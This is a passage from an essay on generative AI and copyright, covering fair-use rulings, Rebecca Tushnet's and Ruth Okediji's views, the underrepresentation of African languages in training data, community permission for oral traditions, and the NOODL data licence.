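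The ruling is compatible with much of what other courts had said. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) described a developing consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, meaning it gives the copied material a substantially new purpose. But ROSS had built a specialised product to compete with the company whose work it copied. A developer that trained a news-writing system on a rival's articles would be closer to ROSS's position than the maker of a general chatbot would be.

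Courts must also decide whether a model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if users can extract that work fairly easily. A company that offered such a model for download might then be distributing the work, whether or not the training was fair use. They consider this outcome unsatisfactory but likely under current law. Lemley previously represented Anthropic and Meta in these disputes, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

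### Tushnet's case against using copyright

Rebecca Tushnet, who joined the Center's board with Okediji in 2017, thinks that copyright is the wrong way to regulate generative AI. She is no enthusiast for the technology and doubts that most of it is good for society. In March 2026, six months before the Third Circuit's decision, she explained her position in Harvard Magazine's *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?*

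Tushnet would look mainly at what a model produces. Training is not fair if it leads the model to produce infringing copies every time someone uses it, but the developer has a good case if the model never does. If a model occasionally produces a copy, she would ask whether an innocent request was enough to produce it or whether the user was deliberately trying to get it.

Okediji rejects the argument that AI training becomes unfair when the results compete with human work. Record players put restaurant musicians out of work, but copyright law did not treat that as infringement. She also worries about recognising a market for training licences. If copyright owners could defeat fair use by saying they wanted to charge for training, they could say the same about criticism and commentary.

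Finally, she expects most of the money to go to large copyright owners. They might pay their current authors once, but later contracts would offer little or nothing extra for AI training. In her view, artists lack market power more than they lack rights. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and McSherry (2026) similarly argue in *EFF to Courts* that using copyright to protect powerful rightsholders' profits helps neither the public nor individual artists.

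The best reply is that an AI company copies novels to build a product that may compete with novelists, whereas the maker of a record player did not have to copy the restaurant musicians' work. Chhabria took this difference seriously in the Meta case. The ROSS decision is also a problem for Tushnet. ROSS trained its search engine to point users to court opinions, which anyone may copy, rather than to reproduce Westlaw's headnotes. A test based on outputs would seem to favour ROSS, but ROSS lost because of what it had copied and what it was trying to build.

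The reply is weaker for a general chatbot. Westlaw and ROSS competed for the same customers, but a novelist would struggle to prove that a chatbot had reduced sales of a particular book. A judge would also have to separate the harm caused by copying that book from the harm caused by cheap machine-written fiction in general, which would exist even if the developer had left the book out of the training data.

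A 1994 ruling by a federal appeals court in New York also partly addresses Tushnet's concern about licensing. It limited the relevant licensing markets to those that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers already sell licences for AI training, but few authors would license a hostile review. Courts could therefore recognise a market for AI training licences without creating one for hostile reviews.

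Her prediction about who would be paid is harder to rebut, because a publisher with enough bargaining power can make authors sign away their AI rights. Still, it concerns the effects of a ruling, not whether the copying was fair. Authors who kept their rights could also refuse to let companies train on their books, however much the companies offered to pay.

Okediji's questions in 2023 and her comment in 2024 do not show whether she agrees with Tushnet. Her proposals on community permission and attribution address the use of knowledge and stories that copyright often fails to protect, an issue that neither side in these lawsuits is contesting.

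## Okediji on Africa and the data behind AI

Okediji made these proposals in an online conversation about Africa and AI, probably on 22 October 2025. The Institutional Data Initiative, a project of the Harvard Law School Library, hosted it during Open Access Week. The date comes from the event notice, Harvard Law School's *Pathways for Diverse Data in AI* (2025), which lists Amanda Watson, the head of the library, as moderator. The library's later, undated account has the same title but describes a conversation with Greg Leppert, the Initiative's executive director. The two almost certainly refer to the same event.

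Leppert developed the Initiative at the library's Innovation Lab, whose faculty director is Jonathan Zittrain. According to Harvard Law Today's *Food for AI thought and the library initiative improving AI's digital diet*, Leppert is also the Berkman Klein Center's chief technologist. The Initiative belongs to the library, not the Center.

The Library Innovation Lab (2024) announced the Initiative's launch on 12 December 2024. The Initiative, which Microsoft and OpenAI support, helps libraries, museums and government agencies publish their collections as data that AI developers and other researchers can use. In Harvard Law Today's *Harvard's Library Innovation Lab launches initiative to use public domain data*, Leppert said that many groups were "massively underrepresented" in training data. He cited Iceland, whose government made material from its national libraries available for AI because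 it feared that models would neglect the country's language and culture.

### Her argument

Okediji began her discussion of the data behind AI by saying that large parts of the world's population "just are not showing up in any of that data at all", and that Africa had long been "badly misrepresented, not represented, partially represented". She thought more text would not solve this because most of the world "is not actually a literary culture". A model that learns from writing misses much of what people pass on by speaking, performing or working together.

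She then noted that developers have often taken the data they do have from social media and the wider internet without users' knowledge or permission. She called the idea of a privacy jurisprudence in sub-Saharan Africa "pretty shallow", but treated this as an opportunity for African countries to rethink privacy and property law with AI in mind and decide what the technology may and may not do.

Her main proposal was that anyone who records a community's stories or data should have "the permission and the authorization of these communities". She also proposed crediting the community an oral tradition comes from. According to Harvard Law School's account, she wanted a partnership between communities and technology instead of extraction.

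Okediji saw a risk that if every community or country insists on controlling its own data, the data could end up in separate silos that nobody can combine. She hoped that a common interest in accurate language models would "spur some multinational convergence, at least on basic principles". She also wanted librarians to help develop the models, because a library places each topic in a network of related information.

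### The languages in a million books

The Initiative's own data is one way to test her claim about representation. On 12 June 2025 the Initiative released the text of 983,004 out-of-copyright books, which Harvard had scanned with Google from 2006 onwards. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) analysed the languages of the full collection of 1,075,899 volumes, which includes the released books. The library's catalogue gives one main language for most volumes.

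| Main language in the catalogue | Volumes | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| English | 506,900 | 47.11% |
| German | 157,745 | 14.66% |
| French | 134,854 | 12.53% |
| Arabic | 3,337 | 0.31% |
| Icelandic | 2,340 | 0.22% |
| Welsh | 1,678 | 0.16% |
| Serbian (30th on the list) | 848 | 0.08% |

No language native to sub-Saharan Africa is among the top thirty, so none can have more than 848 catalogued volumes. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers but far fewer books in the collection than Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million speakers.

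The researchers also counted languages with a program that infers the language of each short passage from its three-letter sequences. It labelled about 539 million tokens, or 0.22% of the total, as Nigerian Pidgin, but most of these are probably English. The program evidently mixed up similar languages, because it also labelled 652 million tokens as Interlingua, an artificial language that linguists published in 1951, although most of the books with a known date appeared between 1820 and 1920. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that such detection can never be fully accurate and advise users to compare it with the catalogue.

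A later release did little to close the gap. English (2026) announced 1.47 million newspaper pages from 1795 to 1930 in *Historical newspapers dataset released*. According to the Boston Public Library, which supplied them, the papers are from Massachusetts and mostly in English, with some in Yiddish, German, Swedish and French.

These figures support Okediji, within limits. Commercial developers also train on huge amounts of web text, so a library's holdings cannot show how much African material a particular chatbot was trained on. Even small holdings can matter, because a few dozen books would supply a few million tokens, and Cargnelutti and colleagues note that this many can make an important difference to a model's ability in a language with little digital text.

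Counting languages doesn't measure misrepresentation, which may be the harder problem. The collection is concentrated in the decades when European states colonised most of Africa, and the researchers warn users about racism and colonial attitudes in the books. A model could learn a good deal about Nigeria from these books, but mostly as British officials and missionaries described it. Adding more books of this kind would add data about Africa without giving Africans more say in how they are described.

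The way libraries organise knowledge has a similar history. Only 43% of the volumes had any subject information, and the labels were inconsistent. The researchers therefore trained a small model on some of the existing records and used it to assign a broad topic to about 93% of the collection. The model matched the librarians' classification for 978 of 1,000 test volumes, which shows how useful librarians' work can be to AI developers. But the topics were the main classes of the Library of Congress system, which dates from the nineteenth century. It gives the history of the Americas two classes and puts Africa in one with Europe, Asia and Australia. Librarians could supply the network of information that Okediji admires, but they would have to revise parts of it.

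### Recording what people say

Okediji's remark that most of the world is not a literary culture is too strong if it refers to reading, since most adults can read. It makes more sense as a claim about where people keep their knowledge. Someone may read a newspaper in English but know their family's history, songs and farming methods only from conversation in another language, and scanning more books will not capture that knowledge.

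*Promoting AI for Good in the Global South* (Cashdan, 2025) describes a method that Gloria Emezue, a professor at a Nigerian federal university, presented as "data farming". African researchers make recordings in communities, use them to build AI tools, and arrange for some of the benefits to return to the speakers. This is close to the partnership Okediji described, but it depends on researchers having the time and money to maintain their relationship with the communities.

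### Who can give permission

Recording also shows why existing law does not give communities the control she wants. Suppose a woman in western Kenya lets a researcher record her telling a folk tale. Privacy law may protect her voice, because it can identify her, but it does not protect the tale. Copyright may protect the recording, but the researcher or the university could own that copyright. The community that has told the tale for generations may have no right that the researcher or university must respect.

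Privacy law in the region has more substance than the phrase "pretty shallow" might suggest. South Africa passed a general data protection act in 2013, Kenya in 2019 and Nigeria in 2023. In 2021 Kenya's High Court blocked the government's rollout of a national identity card because officials had not first assessed the risks to people's data. But "jurisprudence" usually means the rulings and legal reasoning that build up around statutes, and a few examples cannot show how developed these are across more than forty countries. Her remark may be fair about case law and enforcement, more so in some countries than in others.

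Stronger privacy law would not settle who can permit use of the tale. The woman can consent to the use of her voice. Her village might claim the story, but so might the next village, or people across the border who tell it differently. If any one of them can license it, the others have no control, but if all must agree, one refusal could stop the project. A government could decide for everyone, but it might favour its own interests over those of a minority whose stories it was licensing.

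At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, Melissa Omino, who heads a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, distinguished between language communities and data communities. She wanted communities to own their data as well as consent to its use, according to Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025). The distinction matters because millions of people may speak a language that only a few hundred have helped to record. The smaller group can organise and vote, but it has a weaker claim to speak for a tradition that all the speakers share.

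Organisations that hold permission rights today often represent neither group. Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, describe JW300, a set of religious texts translated into more than 300 languages. African researchers used it to build language tools until the copyright holder withdrew it, which set their work back. A rule requiring the owner's permission would have made no difference, since the owner had refused. Okediji's earlier work for Nigeria on the Marrakesh Treaty reduced owners' power to refuse permission. Her newer proposal is compatible with that work because it would give power to communities that copyright usually leaves out, but a new right of refusal could also block useful work.

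Attribution is easier than permission, because a dataset's publisher can credit several communities for the same story. A chatbot's answer is harder to credit, since it may draw on thousands of sources and there is usually no record of which ones shaped a sentence. Okediji's proposal would therefore work better as a rule for dataset publishers than as a rule for every answer a model gives.

The Initiative's book collection is a difficult case for her principle. If a missionary published a collection of Igbo stories in 1890, the book is out of copyright, and a library can release it without permission. Giving Igbo communities a veto would restrict a work that the public has been free to copy for decades. Adding a note about where the stories came from would be much less burdensome.

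### The NOODL licence

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, is a practical attempt to give African communities more control over their data. Omino designed it with Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria, and they launched it in Dakar on 6 September 2024. The license does not appear in the library's account of Okediji's conversation.

Standard open licences give everyone the same terms. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, argue that this is unfair when some users already control the computing power and other resources they need to profit from the data. NOODL therefore has two sets of terms:

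- **Users in developing countries**, meaning any country the World Bank does not class as high-income, can use and modify the data free of charge. They must credit the contributors, share any modified dataset on the same terms and generally keep it within developing countries.
- **Users elsewhere** must also pay a royalty or provide another benefit before they use the data. The dataset's provider chooses the benefit, which could be money, access to computers or training for local researchers.

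CIPIT, the technology law centre that Omino heads, also promotes a "split sheet", on which contributors record at the start who did what and what percentage each contributed. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* presents this as a way to handle credit for datasets that many people have worked on.

In 2025, Maseno University in Kenya became the first to use the licence, applying it to recordings of Dholuo, a language with about five million speakers. People who had helped create the dataset attended workshops on how to share it and chose NOODL themselves. Under its terms, a start-up in Nairobi could build a Dholuo voice assistant without paying. A company in California would first have to offer the benefit the provider had set, perhaps a year of free computing time for the university.

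A company in Shenzhen could use the recordings on the same terms as the one in Nairobi. Tarkowski (2026) pointed out in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* that the obligations for rich countries did not apply to China, even though it has some of the world's largest AI companies. If the World Bank reclassified China, the licence would still allow a five-year grace period. Lelapa AI, an African research lab, avoided this problem in its own licence, Esethu, by separating Africa from the rest of the world.

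Enforcement is the larger difficulty. A provider might never discover that a foreign company had trained on the recordings, and a small university would struggle to sue one that refused to pay. NOODL also does not settle who speaks for a community, because the "dataset provider" who grants the rights can be any person or organisation. The Maseno workshops made the decision more democratic, but the licence did not require them.

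Few people have adopted NOODL so far. In April 2026, Tarkowski described it as a single licence applied to a single dataset. However, Creative Commons' *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026) suggests that licences like NOODL could complement CC licences. It acknowledges concerns that CC licences sometimes enable extractive use of African data.

### The case for open data

The best argument against NOODL is that African languages need more use, and each condition gives developers a reason to go elsewhere. A company that can add Dholuo to its model for free may do so. If it has to negotiate with a university first, it may decide that five million speakers are not worth the trouble, and those speakers will get a worse product. Okediji wants African communities to have better representation and more control, but in a case like this they may have to trade some of one for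 the other.

Open sharing has also helped African researchers. Masakhane, a network that works on African languages, has more than 2,000 members, and people have downloaded KenCorpus, a collection of Kenyan language data, more than 500,000 times. Okorie and Marivate credit openness with much of this progress. Standard terms, which many funders require, also let a researcher combine several datasets without comparing a separate contract for each.

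But open terms can let a company sell contributors a product built from data they donated. Ugandan, Tanzanian and Kenyan volunteers, for example, gave voice recordings to one project under a licence that allowed commercial use. A foreign company with more computers may also reach the market before local developers can use the same data. Open licensing is probably better when the main danger is that nobody will build anything in a language. NOODL's terms make more sense when companies already want the data, because the data's owners can then bargain with them.

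### Data sovereignty and the risk of silos

Okediji's worry about silos is about **data sovereignty**, the claim of a people or state to decide how others collect and use data about them. Governments often pursue it by requiring companies to store data inside the country. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* argues that this gives them less control than they expect, because a few foreign companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Huawei, run much of the continent's cloud computing. A server in Lagos gives Nigeria little power if a foreign company owns both the server and the software that makes the data useful.

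Broad storage rules can also keep local developers from using shared datasets. A team building a Swahili model would want recordings from both Kenya and Tanzania, and conflicting rules could prevent it from combining them. Narrower rules for health or election data are easier to defend, since a leak could do serious harm and developers rarely need such data to teach a model a language.

Shared international principles would help with the Swahili case. Countries might agree fairly easily that people should know when someone records them for AI and that datasets should name their sources. The common interest that Okediji relies on is weaker on money. Everyone may want accurate models, but AI companies would like to get the data for free, while communities want a share of the proceeds. Governments also differ. Cashdan reports that in April 2025 a Brazilian official said her government wanted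 a law requiring AI companies to pay creators, with an exemption for non-profit research. At the same meeting, an Argentine campaigner called for broader copyright exceptions so that developers in Latin America and Africa could use more training data.
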